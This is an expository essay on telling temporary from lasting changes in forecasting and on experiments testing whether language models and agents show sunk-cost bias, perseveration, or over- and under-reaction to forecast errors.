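The surcharge is either there or not. A price or a level of demand usually changes every week, and some of each change lasts while the rest disappears. John Muth gave the standard model of this in 1960, and Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, sets it out. Milton Friedman had estimated people's long-run income from a weighted average of their past incomes, with less weight on older years, and Muth asked when that would be the best forecast. (Lang argues that the answer was already implicit in Wold's doctoral thesis of 1938.) In the model, the observed value y is the sum of a hidden level μ and a temporary shock ε, and a permanent shock v moves the level each period:

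yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + vₜ

A temporary shock lasts for one period, while a permanent shock stays in the level for good. The agent sees only y, so it can't tell how much of a surprise came from each. If F is its forecast, the best it can do is to correct the forecast by a fixed fraction α of the latest error:

Fₜ₊₁ = Fₜ + α(yₜ − Fₜ), where α = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

W is the variance of the permanent shocks divided by the variance of the temporary ones. The same forecast applies to every later period, because the agent expects future shocks to average zero.

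The formula for α comes from tracking the agent's uncertainty about the level. Let p be the variance of that uncertainty just before an observation, measured in units of the temporary shocks' variance. The observation adds noise with a variance of 1, so the agent should attribute a share α = p/(p + 1) of any error to the level. After the correction, the variance of the agent's uncertainty is also p/(p + 1), and the next permanent shock adds W. Once p stops changing from one observation to the next, p = α + W. Substituting this into α = p/(p + 1) gives α² = W(1 − α), and the formula is the positive solution.

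If W = 16, the square root is √1.25 ≈ 1.118 and α ≈ 0.94. If W = 0.1, the square root is √41 ≈ 6.403 and α ≈ 0.27. Suppose the forecast is 100 and the agent then observes 150.

| | W = 16 | W = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast after observing 150 | 147.2 | 113.5 |
| Forecast if the next observation is also 150 | 149.8 | 123.4 |
| Forecast if the next observation is 100 | 102.6 | 109.9 |

With W = 16, most of the variation is permanent, and the agent should give its old forecast almost no weight. With W = 0.1, it should treat the jump mainly as noise. If the value really has moved to 150 for good, an agent with W = 0.1 will need eight observations to close 90% of the gap, but this slow adjustment is still correct given what it knows. Using the weight suited to W = 16 (0.94) when W is 0.1 raises the average squared forecast error by 46%, and using the weight suited to W = 0.1 (0.27) when W is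 16 raises it by 97%.

Over-reaction in this model means giving the latest error more weight than W justifies. A weight of 0.5 is an over-reaction when W is 0.1 and an under-reaction when W is 16, so an agent that always used it would make both mistakes. People behave somewhat like this. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) had participants forecast demand from past figures, and found that participants over-reacted to errors in relatively stable settings and under-reacted in relatively unstable ones.

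Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, repeated the two most different conditions with students at two universities. In one condition the level never changed, so the best long-run weight on the latest error was 0, but the original participants used 0.39 and the new ones used 0.37 in Texas and 0.29 in Michigan. In the other condition W was 16 and the best weight was 0.94, but the three groups used 0.70, 0.79 and 0.79. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, report errors in the same two directions for three GPT models.

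The benchmark of 0 is a little strict, because someone who has seen only 30 weeks of demand should still give the next week a weight of about 1/31. But the students' weights were around ten times that. When the level was unstable, they at least roughly doubled their weights, but they should have raised them much more. An experiment needs both settings to show this, because a test with only stable demand would suggest that people over-react, and a test with only unstable demand would suggest that they under-react.

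The fixed weight depends on the shocks having normal distributions with constant variances. It makes the agent treat the same share of an error as permanent, whether the error is 50 or 500. If the level usually stays still but occasionally makes a large jump, a small error is probably noise and a large one probably isn't, so the weight should rise with the size of the error. If the largest shocks are brief spikes, such as a week of panic buying, the weight should fall as the error grows. The model would also suit the purchasing agent poorly, because its temporary shocks last only one period, while even a brief surcharge can last several weeks.

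### How far to move

Signing for the equipment is all or nothing, but many responses can be larger or smaller, and the best size depends on the cost of adjusting. Suppose a warehouse suddenly needs 10 more workers, and having x workers too few or too many costs x² a week. Next week the manager will learn whether the extra work has ended or is permanent. Let p be the probability that it is permanent.

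Suppose first that an agency charges 100 for any change in the number of workers, whatever its size. Hiring all 10 now costs 100, plus another 100 to let them go if the work disappears. Waiting costs 10² = 100 for a week of being short-handed, plus 100 to hire next week if the work stays. The manager should therefore hire now only if p is more than one half. For a shortage of x and a fee of K, the condition is

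x² > 2(1 − p)K

With a fee of 100 and p = ½, the manager should ignore any shortage of fewer than 10 workers. This range is a band of inaction, like the one between the two trigger prices for entering and leaving a market. The band narrows as the manager becomes more confident that the work will last. At p = 0.9, a shortage of five is enough to justify acting.

Now suppose there is no fee, but changing the workforce by m in a week costs m², because training several people at once takes up more and more of the supervisors' time. Economists call such a cost convex, which means that each additional unit costs more than the one before. Once the manager knows the right number of workers, the best way to close a gap is to close about 62% of what remains each week, and a gap of x costs 0.618x² in total. This week's choice should therefore minimise

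m² + (10 − m)² + 0.618 × [p(10 − m)² + (1 − p)m²]

which gives m = 10 × (1 + 0.618p)/2.618.

| Chance that the extra work stays | Hire now, with a fixed fee of 100 | Hire now, with a convex cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3.8 |
| 25% | 0 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 0 or 10 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 10 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 6.2 |

With a fixed fee, hiring one worker costs as much as hiring ten, so small adjustments are never worth making and the manager should either close the whole gap or leave it alone. With a convex cost, each additional worker costs more to hire than the last, so the manager should always close part of the gap but never all of it at once. For example, hiring ten people at once costs 100 in training, while hiring five this week and five next week costs 50 in total.

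The two kinds of cost also lead to different mistakes. With a fixed fee, a small forecast error usually makes no difference, but when p is near 50% it can turn no response into a full one. A manager who hires nobody when p is 49% and 10 people when it is 51% isn't being erratic. With a convex cost, a forecast error changes the response only slightly, but a manager who hires all 10 workers at once has over-reacted even if the work is certain to stay.

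Some costs lie between these two. If each change costs the same amount per worker, with no fee, the manager should again do nothing within a band, but outside it should move only as far as the edge. If the agent can add but never remove, the band has only one edge. Bernanke shows that an investor who can buy any amount of an irreversible asset should hold the larger of the amount already owned and the current target. A fall in the target does not change what the investor already holds. The target is also lower than it would be if the asset were easy to sell, because the investor foresees being stuck with it.

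A partial move can also provide information, as the product trial in the first section did. In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent has to travel to one of two rewards, and its movement carries a penalty that rises with the square of its effort. If the agent can observe the uncertain reward more accurately from some positions, it is often best to move to one of them before choosing.

Language-model agents face fixed costs too. Many resend their whole history to the model with every call and pay for it each time. Schiavo (2026), in *A Sharp Additive Bound for the Threshold Rule in Repeated Rent-or-Buy*, asks when such an agent should pay a fixed price to replace the history with a summary. Under the break-even rule, the agent adds up what it has paid for history since the last summary and summarises again when the total reaches the price of a summary. If each call adds text that costs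 1 to resend and a summary costs 10, the charges after a summary are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the agent summarises at every fourth call. The average cost, including the summary, is 5 a call, which is the lowest possible when the history grows steadily.

If the history grows unevenly, the rule still costs at most twice as much as the best schedule chosen with hindsight. Schiavo also proves a limit that is tighter for long sessions. If the growth has P stretches, each with a constant rate, the agent pays at most 2P − 1 times the price of a summary on top of what the best schedule would cost. If the rate changes once, the agent in the example therefore pays at most 30 extra, however many calls it makes. These results count only the bill, not the harm from information that a summary loses. No fixed rule can avoid all extra cost, because an agent that sees slow growth can't tell whether it will continue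 or a burst will follow.

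## Whether language models persist because of past effort

An agent that resends its history with every call rereads its failed attempts before each choice. If it then persists on a failing path, it may have a sunk-cost bias, but it may also be following up names and ideas in the history, or it might have made the same mistake without the history. Researchers have looked for the bias by describing past spending in written business cases and by setting agents to work after a run of failures. So far they have found much less of it in the written cases than in the agent experiments.

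### Staw's two investments

The best-known written case comes from an experiment that psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976. Participants played a financial executive who gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions for research and development. They then learned how that division had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two. Other participants made only the second decision, after someone else had made the first. Staw found the most escalation among people who had chosen the division themselves and seen it do badly.

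The experiment tests whether responsibility for a decision matters, but not whether the amount spent does, because the first investment was always $10 million. The gap between successful and failing divisions does not by itself show a bias, because five bad years are also evidence about a division's prospects.

Later results with people are mixed. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which participants are responsible for a failure and saw no escalation. Some participants cut the division's funds, and others split the money about evenly. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, also failed to replicate Staw's finding. FORRT's web page on replications of the experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists that failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation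 of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. A model that doesn't escalate in this task is therefore not clearly different from people.

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave versions of the task to OpenAI's o4-mini in 6,500 trials. In the first 2,000, the model decided alone.

| Who made the first investment | How the division did | Average given to it, out of $20 million |
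|---|---|---|
| The model | Badly | 4.65 |
| The model | Well | 14.41 |
| A predecessor | Badly | 5.18 |
| A predecessor | Well | 14.19 |

The model cut funds to a failing division, and cut them slightly more when it had chosen that division itself. This is the reverse of Staw's result, but responsibility may not be the cause. When the model made the choice, Barkett and colleagues also told it that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgement, which might have made it more careful. In the other condition they picked the division at random, so the failing divisions may also have differed between the two conditions.

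In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. In the 500 trials where the vice-president wanted to put more money into a failing division, the model never agreed. The other advisory results are hard to interpret, because Barkett and colleagues describe the same percentages both as support for the vice-president's plan and as support for escalation.

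### Two peers, and an executive with stock options

The model behaved very differently in pairs. Two copies of o4-mini exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment before deciding. When one copy was a vice-president with the final say and the other was an adviser, the pair escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%). When the copies were peers who decided jointly, they escalated in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%).

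These rates are hard to interpret. The experiment didn't test a single copy on the same choice under the same scoring, so it can't show how much of either rate came from the discussion. The reported allocations also contain an error. The average share given to Consumer Products, one of the two divisions, is reported as 0.462 for the unequal pairs and 0.992 for the peers, which are exactly their escalation rates. The average over all trials is reported as 0.487, but those two figures would give about 0.73. The escalation rates may still be correct, but the amounts that peers invested remain unknown.

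Peers might also escalate for reasons other than past investment. The pairs gave one division $12.7 million more than the other on average, so perhaps two peers tend to agree on one division and concentrate the money there. An experimenter could test this by giving the same pairs a choice with no earlier investment.

In the last 2,000 trials, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay, feared losing the job, and held stock options tied to the division. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues attribute this to the character's identity and the combined pressures, but the stock options could be a simpler explanation.

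Suppose each $1 million invested adds $1 million to the declining division's value or $2 million to the growing one's. The firm should put all $50 million into the growing division. But suppose the executive's options pay 1% of any increase in the declining division's value. The executive would earn $500,000 by investing everything there and nothing by investing everything in the growing division. Choosing the declining division would be worse for the firm, but the executive would not be honouring a sunk cost, because someone who had joined last week with the same options would have the same incentive.

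The experiment had no comparison group without the options or without the twenty years of support, so we can't tell which part of the persona was responsible for the result. Barkett and colleagues compared the average allocation with 50%, but an unbiased model might give a declining division a different share. When o4-mini decided alone in the first experiment, it gave the failing division only about 23%, so the persona may have had a larger effect than the comparison with 50% suggests. If a newly hired executive with the same options gave the division just as much, self-interest would be enough to explain the result. If a long-serving executive did so while holding shares in the whole company, attachment to the division would be a better explanation.

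### When the case gives away the answer

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B business cases with or without a sentence about earlier spending and asked it whether to continue. Bose ran twelve versions, which differed in whether the prompt named the sunk-cost effect, whether the case was a textbook one or newly invented, and what personality the prompt gave the model. The sentence about spending had no effect in nine versions and changed the rate of continuing by at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three. Earlier studies of people found an effect of about 35 points.

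The same model can reproduce a textbook result. In a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which the other participants all give an obviously wrong answer, the model never followed them unless the prompt named the experiment, in which case it followed them in 83.3% of trials. Naming the sunk-cost effect made no comparable difference.

A more serious objection is that each case includes a statement that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project is more cost-effective. With so little left to decide, even a biased model might choose correctly. In the first example of the two-step project, an agent could count stopping as a loss of almost three-quarters of its past spending and still behave exactly like an unbiased one.

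To detect a weaker bias, an experimenter would have to vary the expected return as well. If finishing a project costs 10, an unbiased model should continue when the expected return is above 10. Suppose a model follows this rule when there was no earlier investment, but continues at any return above 8 when there was. The past spending has lowered its threshold by 2. Testing only a project with an expected return of 3 would miss this bias, because the model would stop in both cases.

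Other work gives the null result some support. Bose cites a study by Pagliaro (2026) that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three older models on a group of judgement biases that includes sunk cost, and the triggers moved their answers by an average of −2.7 to −7.7 percentage points. Those averages also include anchoring and other biases, so they are weak evidence about sunk cost in particular.

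### Ten searches in the wrong direction

Xiao and Yu put the failed work into the agent's record instead of describing it in a case. They built 200 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents and a question that takes four of them to answer. In one world, the question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The useful documents lead from the event to a delegation, then to its leader, Dagny Hollman, and finally to Cobalt Laboratories. Other documents lead from the organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and a company called Meridian Analytics, which is unrelated to the answer.

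Before the agent makes its first choice, its record contains ten searches along the wrong chain. They look like its own tool calls, with the results the search tool would have returned. The agent then gets a message to continue from where it left off, with 12 calls left for searching and opening documents. Xiao and Yu count the agent as having switched if at least one of its searches returns mostly documents from the useful chain.

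The neutral history for comparison has the same format and almost the same length, but uses documents from neither chain. If p₀ is the switching rate with no history, p_N the rate after a neutral history and p_D the rate after a dead-end history, then

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The first bracket is the effect of the history's length, and the second is the additional effect of its dead-end content. For Qwen3-Next, the three rates were 100%, 87% and 23.5%, so switching fell by 76.5 percentage points, 13 from length and 63.5 from dead-end content.

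| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 (−1.9 to 1.9) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 (0.9 to 7.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 (2.1 to 9.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 (3.3 to 11.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 (4.0 to 12.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 (4.4 to 12.6) |
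| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 (10.3 to 20.6) |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 (12.4 to 23.4) |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 (55.3 to 70.1) |

Eight of the nine models switched less after the dead-end history, but of those eight, all but Qwen3-Next still switched more than 80% of the time. Qwen3-Next switched much less after only two dead-end steps. More capable models were not reliably less affected, since the effect was larger in Opus 5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Xiao and Yu could not run this test on a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because its safety filter blocks invented tool histories.

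The neutral and dead-end histories contain the same number of searches, so the amount of past effort can't by itself explain the difference. The dead-end history also contains leads, such as the name Ilsa Kalvane, and the phrase "where you left off" directs the agent to continue with a particular line of search. An agent could do that without giving any weight to the ten searches already made. Switching is an imperfect measure of harm. An agent that answered after one or two unhelpful searches would count as not switching, and the comparison doesn't show how many wrong answers the history caused.

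To test whether it mattered who had done the work, Xiao and Yu presented the dead-end steps as a list of notes, written either by the agent itself or by a previous assistant. They detected no difference in switching for any model, and for eight of the ten models they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less after somebody else's work, the opposite of what we would expect if personal responsibility caused persistence, though this may be chance. The larger cuts that o4-mini made to its own failed choices are also evidence against responsibility as the cause.

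This doesn't rule out every kind of sunk-cost bias. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* points out that recent studies suggest people may also persist because of other people's investments. In addition, the ownership test used notes, whereas the main result came from tool calls. If notes reduced switching less than tool calls did, there was a smaller effect for ownership to change.

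Xiao and Yu also rigged the first five searches to favour the dead end, so that agents made the bad start themselves. Qwen3-Next reached an unrigged search in only 25 of 200 trials, but switched in 24 of those. Opus 5 reached an unrigged search in 199 trials and switched in 85% of them, while Haiku 4.5 did so in 76 and switched in about half. These rates aren't comparable with the ones for planted histories, because the agents that kept searching may have been those most willing to try something else.

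### The same mistake without the memory

If an agent persists because of the record in its context, deleting that record should help. *AgentSwing* (2026) describes a web agent running on gpt-oss-120B that got stuck in noisy, repetitive searches, then searched with a clearer direction after the system discarded its accumulated context. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the paper's method.

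*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) has broader but less direct evidence. When an agent made a tool call outside a task's standard path, its next call was more likely to be off the path too, by about 25 percentage points in runs that failed and 21 in runs that succeeded. Each wrong call may have made the record more misleading, but a difficult part of a task could also cause two wrong calls in a row. Another test of whether early deviations caused later ones was inconclusive, because the runs that deviated early had already been following the path less closely.

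*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tests agents on visual puzzles that they solve through a screen, where some moves make a puzzle impossible to complete. After reaching such a dead end, the agents tried again with different amounts of information about the failed attempt. They reached exactly the same dead end in 79% of retries, and agents with the full history did so at least as often as agents without it. This probably happens because the same model makes the same plan when it faces the same puzzle, since an agent with no record of an attempt can't be trying to justify the effort it made.

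The memories were also not very useful. All 24 summaries of failed attempts gave faulty execution or missing observations as the cause, such as a click that had not registered. None mentioned that the puzzle had run out of free holes, and 15 included instructions to resume the failed attempt. An agent may need its history to avoid repeating a mistake, but that history has to identify the mistake.

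In Xiao and Yu's experiment, all nine models always switched when they had no history, so the planted record caused their persistence. The puzzle-solving agents, by contrast, made mistakes without any record.

### Giving up a half-full net

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) adapted a fishing game that measures how long a player sticks to a goal. The player has 300 rounds to fill as many nets as possible. In each round the player can take some crab, octopus or fish, but a net holds only one kind, and switching to another kind empties the net. The amounts on offer drift from round to round and sometimes jump.

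Suppose a full net holds 33, and the player has 20 crab and can take either 2 crab or 6 octopus in every round from now on. Finishing with crab would take seven rounds and starting again with octopus would take six, so the player should empty the net. If it had 24 crab, it would need only five more rounds and should continue with crab. The catch so far reduces the work that remains, so it isn't a sunk cost, though a player can still give it too much weight.

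To measure this, Molinaro and colleagues used a model that searches ahead through later rounds and calculates the value of abandoning the current goal. They estimated each player's indifference point, which is the value at which the player was equally likely to abandon or continue. An optimal player has an indifference point of 0, and a player that persists too long has a higher one.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Best alternative chosen after abandoning |
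|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not appear because it hardly ever gave up. It never abandoned the kind it had first chosen in 30 of its 40 runs, and did so only once in each of the other ten. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour, gave up too soon. Qwen3 32B had roughly the same indifference point as people and Gemini 2.5 Pro but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched. Gemini's human-like score may also be partly due to its training, since the original human data were public.

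A high indifference point shows that a player persists too long, but not why. The player may want to make its earlier rounds worthwhile, expect poor offers to improve, or repeat its last choice. An experimenter could give the player a net already holding 20 crab that someone else caught, and keep all the later offers the same. If this player gave up more readily than one that had spent several rounds catching the 20 crab itself, past effort would be a plausible cause of the second player's persistence.

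A serious possibility is that language models simply repeat their earlier choices. In another of Molinaro and colleagues' games, the player chooses a potion and guesses its recipe, and loses nothing by choosing a different potion next time. With its randomness setting at zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as in the previous trial 97% of the time, but got only 6% of recipes right. GPT-5.4, playing through a web interface, also tended to repeat its choices whether or not they worked. This is perseveration in a game where the player has no accumulated progress to protect.

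A long record doesn't seem to cause the persistence either. Molinaro and colleagues cut the history available to the models from as many as 188 trials to as few as 12, and the models' choice of potions hardly changed. But a 12-trial history still shows a model what it chose last time.

### Information that does not reach the choice

An agent can also make a bad choice even when the model contains information about a better one. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-oss-20B. The tasks were shopping on a simulated website and crossing a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles while seeing only the adjacent squares. On the grid, Qwen2.5-7B got into a loop, alternating between two moves, in 81.2% of its runs.

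For each model, Luo and colleagues trained a readout, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict how good each available action was. On the grid, a good move left a short route to the goal on the map seen so far. In the shop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that point and averaging its rewards. They then compared the readout's top-ranked action with the one the model preferred.

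On the grid, the readout was right and the model was wrong in 34.2% to 58.3% of situations, depending on the model. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%. In the shop, the readout was right and the model was wrong in 39.8% to 43.9% of situations, and the reverse happened in 8.3% to 12.7%. The gap was widest for Qwen2.5-7B on the grid, where the readout identified the best move in about 98% of situations and the model chose it in about 41%.

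Luo and colleagues trained the readout on correct answers, and they could also recover the map from the activations, so the readout may be doing some of the evaluation that the model never did. The result therefore doesn't show that the model had worked out the best move and then ignored it. Pushing the activations in the readout's direction had little consistent effect on the model's choices, so although the information was readable, it may not have been in a form that the model used.

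Luo and colleagues had more success with another intervention. They measured how the activations changed when one action became more valuable than another, and used these changes to steer the model towards the action that the readout ranked highest. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on the grid rose from 14% to 30%, and the share of its runs with loops fell from 85% to 64%. The other two models improved less on the grid, and all three did somewhat better in the shop.

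An agent that loops because it fails to use such information has a different problem from an agent with a sunk-cost bias. The looping agent may put no value on its past moves, so telling it to ignore them is unlikely to help. The same failure might lead a model to recommend stopping when it reads about a failing project but carry on when it has to act. Luo and colleagues did not test this, and the models they used are much weaker than the best current ones.

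### Reading about past work and carrying it

The written cases and the agent experiments give the model different problems. In Bose's cases, the earlier spending is one fact alongside an explicit statement about the future, and the alternative is to stop. Xiao and Yu's agents have to recognise that a path is useless and think of another one, while reading a record that covers only the useless path. A model could therefore show no sunk-cost effect in the first test and persist in the second without giving any weight to what it has spent.

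This seems the best explanation of the difference, although the studies used different models, and it doesn't explain every result. In Barkett and colleagues' experiment, the peers escalated almost every time in a written case. Their conversation was part of the context by the time they decided, but the unequal pairs also had a conversation and escalated less than half as often.

A researcher could test the explanation by giving an agent the same ten dead-end searches and telling it, in one added sentence, that this path cannot lead to the answer. If the agent then switched almost every time, it had probably been failing to recognise the dead end. To test for a sunk-cost bias, the researcher could keep the original searches and tell one agent that each had cost a cent and another that each had cost $50. Both agents would have the same amount left to spend and face the same prices from then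 on. An agent with a sunk-cost bias should switch less often after the expensive searches, but the price should make no difference to an agent that is merely following leads.

The two problems also need different remedies. Hiding past costs might help an agent with a sunk-cost bias, but an agent that is following old leads would still have those leads in its record. It would do better if the record explained why they had failed, which the summaries in *LongPuzzleBench* did not do.

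## Whether language models can tell a temporary change from a lasting one

An agent may persist with a failing plan because it misses a change, or drop a good plan because it mistakes a brief setback for a lasting one. Researchers have tested language models for both mistakes by asking them for forecasts and having them make repeated choices in settings that change without warning. In most of these tests, a model can change its answer in the next round with little or no penalty. It therefore has almost nothing to gain by waiting to commit, and its mistakes are more likely to come from misjudging the change.

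### Forecasting a series of known persistence

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, designed a forecasting experiment for people that other researchers have since given to language models. A computer generates a series in which each value depends on the one before:

xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + εₜ₊₁

Here ε is a new random shock with a standard deviation of 20, and ρ is the series' persistence, the share of the latest value that carries over to the next round. If ρ is 0, every shock lasts only one round and the best forecast is always 0. If ρ is 1, the series is a random walk, in which every shock is permanent and the best forecast is the latest value. If ρ is 0.6 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 30 for the next round and 18 for the one after.

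Each of 207 participants saw 40 past values of a series with one of six levels of persistence. They then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds, so they forecast most values twice, first from two rounds away and then from one. The revision is the change from the first forecast to the second, and the error is the outcome minus the second forecast. Afrouzi and colleagues then fitted the line

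error = a + b × revision

If a forecaster makes full use of the news, the slope b is 0, because nothing it already knows can predict its errors. If it instead raises a forecast from 0 to 20 after a high value, and the outcome is 10 on average, the average error is −10 for a revision of 20, so b is −0.5. A negative slope is the usual sign of over-reaction. People's slopes were most negative when shocks were temporary.

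In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave this task to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, using lists of numbers instead of graphs. They then trained added weights, totaling less than 1% of the model's size, on about 30,000 examples whose answers were the best possible forecasts. The table compares the model before and after this training on series it had not seen. It also compares how much the forecasts for the next round varied with how much the best forecasts should vary according to the equation above.

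| Persistence | Slope before | Slope after | Standard deviation of best forecasts | Of Qwen's forecasts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.073 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.059 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.068 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.045 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.003 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.027 | No fixed value | 164.3 | 157.1 |

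Before training, every slope was clearly negative, and the slopes were steepest for temporary shocks, as they are for people. After training, none differed significantly from zero.

The slopes are weaker evidence of over-reaction than they look, because random errors in the forecasts also make the slope negative. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues warned of this in *Overreaction and Working Memory* (2020), an earlier version of their study. A forecast that is too high by accident produces both an upward revision and a negative error. On the random walk, random errors with a standard deviation of about 15 in each forecast would produce a slope of −0.26 without any over-reaction.

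The spread of the forecasts is more convincing. When persistence was 0, Qwen's forecasts should all have been 0, but they varied almost as much as the series itself, as they would if the model had repeated the latest value. The question may have encouraged this, because Gao and colleagues asked for the predicted change from the latest value. A model that always answered "no change" would be right on a random walk, but at a persistence of 0 it would be as wrong as this table suggests Qwen was.

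Training brought the spread of the next-round forecasts close to the right level for every persistence from 0.4 to 0.8. It worked less well for forecasts two rounds ahead, which still averaged 6 instead of 0 when persistence was 0, with a standard deviation of 12. These forecasts are also used to calculate the revisions, so their erratic movements pull the slope towards zero and make the training look more effective than it was.

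### Next week and next season

Some older models did better than Qwen at forecasting the next value. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) showed six models charts of the same kind of series and measured implied persistence, which is how far a forecast rises when the latest value rises by 1. Afrouzi and colleagues had found that people's implied persistence was about 0.45 when the true figure was 0. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true figure at every level, while three smaller models overestimated persistence, as people had. The difference from Qwen could be due to the models, the charts or how the question was asked.

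The three large models also made the human mistake when they forecast five rounds ahead, where errors about persistence matter more. If persistence is 0.6, only 8% of a shock remains after five rounds, but a forecaster who thinks it is 0.8 will expect 33%. The purchasing agent in the surcharge example needs this longer forecast to decide about the equipment, so forecasting next week's bill accurately isn't enough. When Bini and colleagues told the models the form of the equation, but not the value of ρ, the models' forecasts for the next round became more biased.

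More capable models do worse at forecasting series in which exponential growth is followed by a fall. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced them. They gave the models 60 steps of growth as unlabelled numbers and asked for a range of forecasts for up to 210 steps ahead. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between general capability and accuracy was −0.62. When growth was linear before a similar fall, the correlation was +0.61. The more capable models identified the exponential growth and extrapolated it, so the upper ends of their ranges were far too high once growth stopped.

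Nobody could have predicted from those numbers when the measure would come, but a good forecast range would have allowed for it. The same reversal appeared in 1,339 pre-vaccine measles seasons in American states, although Merrill and colleagues had not selected those seasons for a sudden fall. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.42 for those sixteen weeks ahead.

Telling the models what the numbers measured sometimes helped. On COVID-19 cases, naming the country and the starting date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. On hyperinflation it made no difference, although the models could identify the crises when asked. For Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its central forecast hardly reflected this possibility and was about seven million times too high.

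### Too much weight on noise, too little on lasting change

The demand-forecasting task described earlier can reveal both over-reaction and under-reaction. Zhang and colleagues tested language models on it in a stable market, where the level of demand never changes, and in a changing market, where most changes last. The table shows how much weight four of the models put on their latest forecast error.

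| Model | Stable market (best weight 0) | Changing market (best weight 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |

If demand is 50 units above the forecast for one week in the stable market, Qwen 72B raises its next forecast by 20 units when it should not raise it at all. After the same error in the changing market, DeepSeek-V3 raises its forecast by 13 units when it should raise it by 47. All four models gave more weight to the error when changes lasted, but the increase was far too small.

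Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models react less than people, for whom they report weights of 0.59 and 0.89. But the students in the replications mentioned earlier had much lower weights in the stable market, and compared with those students, LLaMA and Qwen react to noise about as much. The models date from 2023 or 2024, and the experiment did not use reasoning modes, so the exact weights are weak evidence about current models.

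### When a loss is a sign of change

In a reversal-learning task, a player chooses between two options and has to notice when the better one becomes the worse one. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) had models choose between two planets 250 times, winning or losing 100 coins each time. The game had three states. In two of them, one planet paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and in the third, both paid off half the time. The game moved to another state once the player had mostly chosen the target planet, or after 16 rounds at the latest. The models were told that the better planet might change several times. They saw their full record but could answer only with a single letter.

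The states followed either a fixed cycle or a random order. In the table, regret is the expected number of coins lost by choosing the worse planet over up to 20 rounds after a change.

| Player | Order | Switched after a loss | Choices before leaving the old planet | Regret | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
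| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
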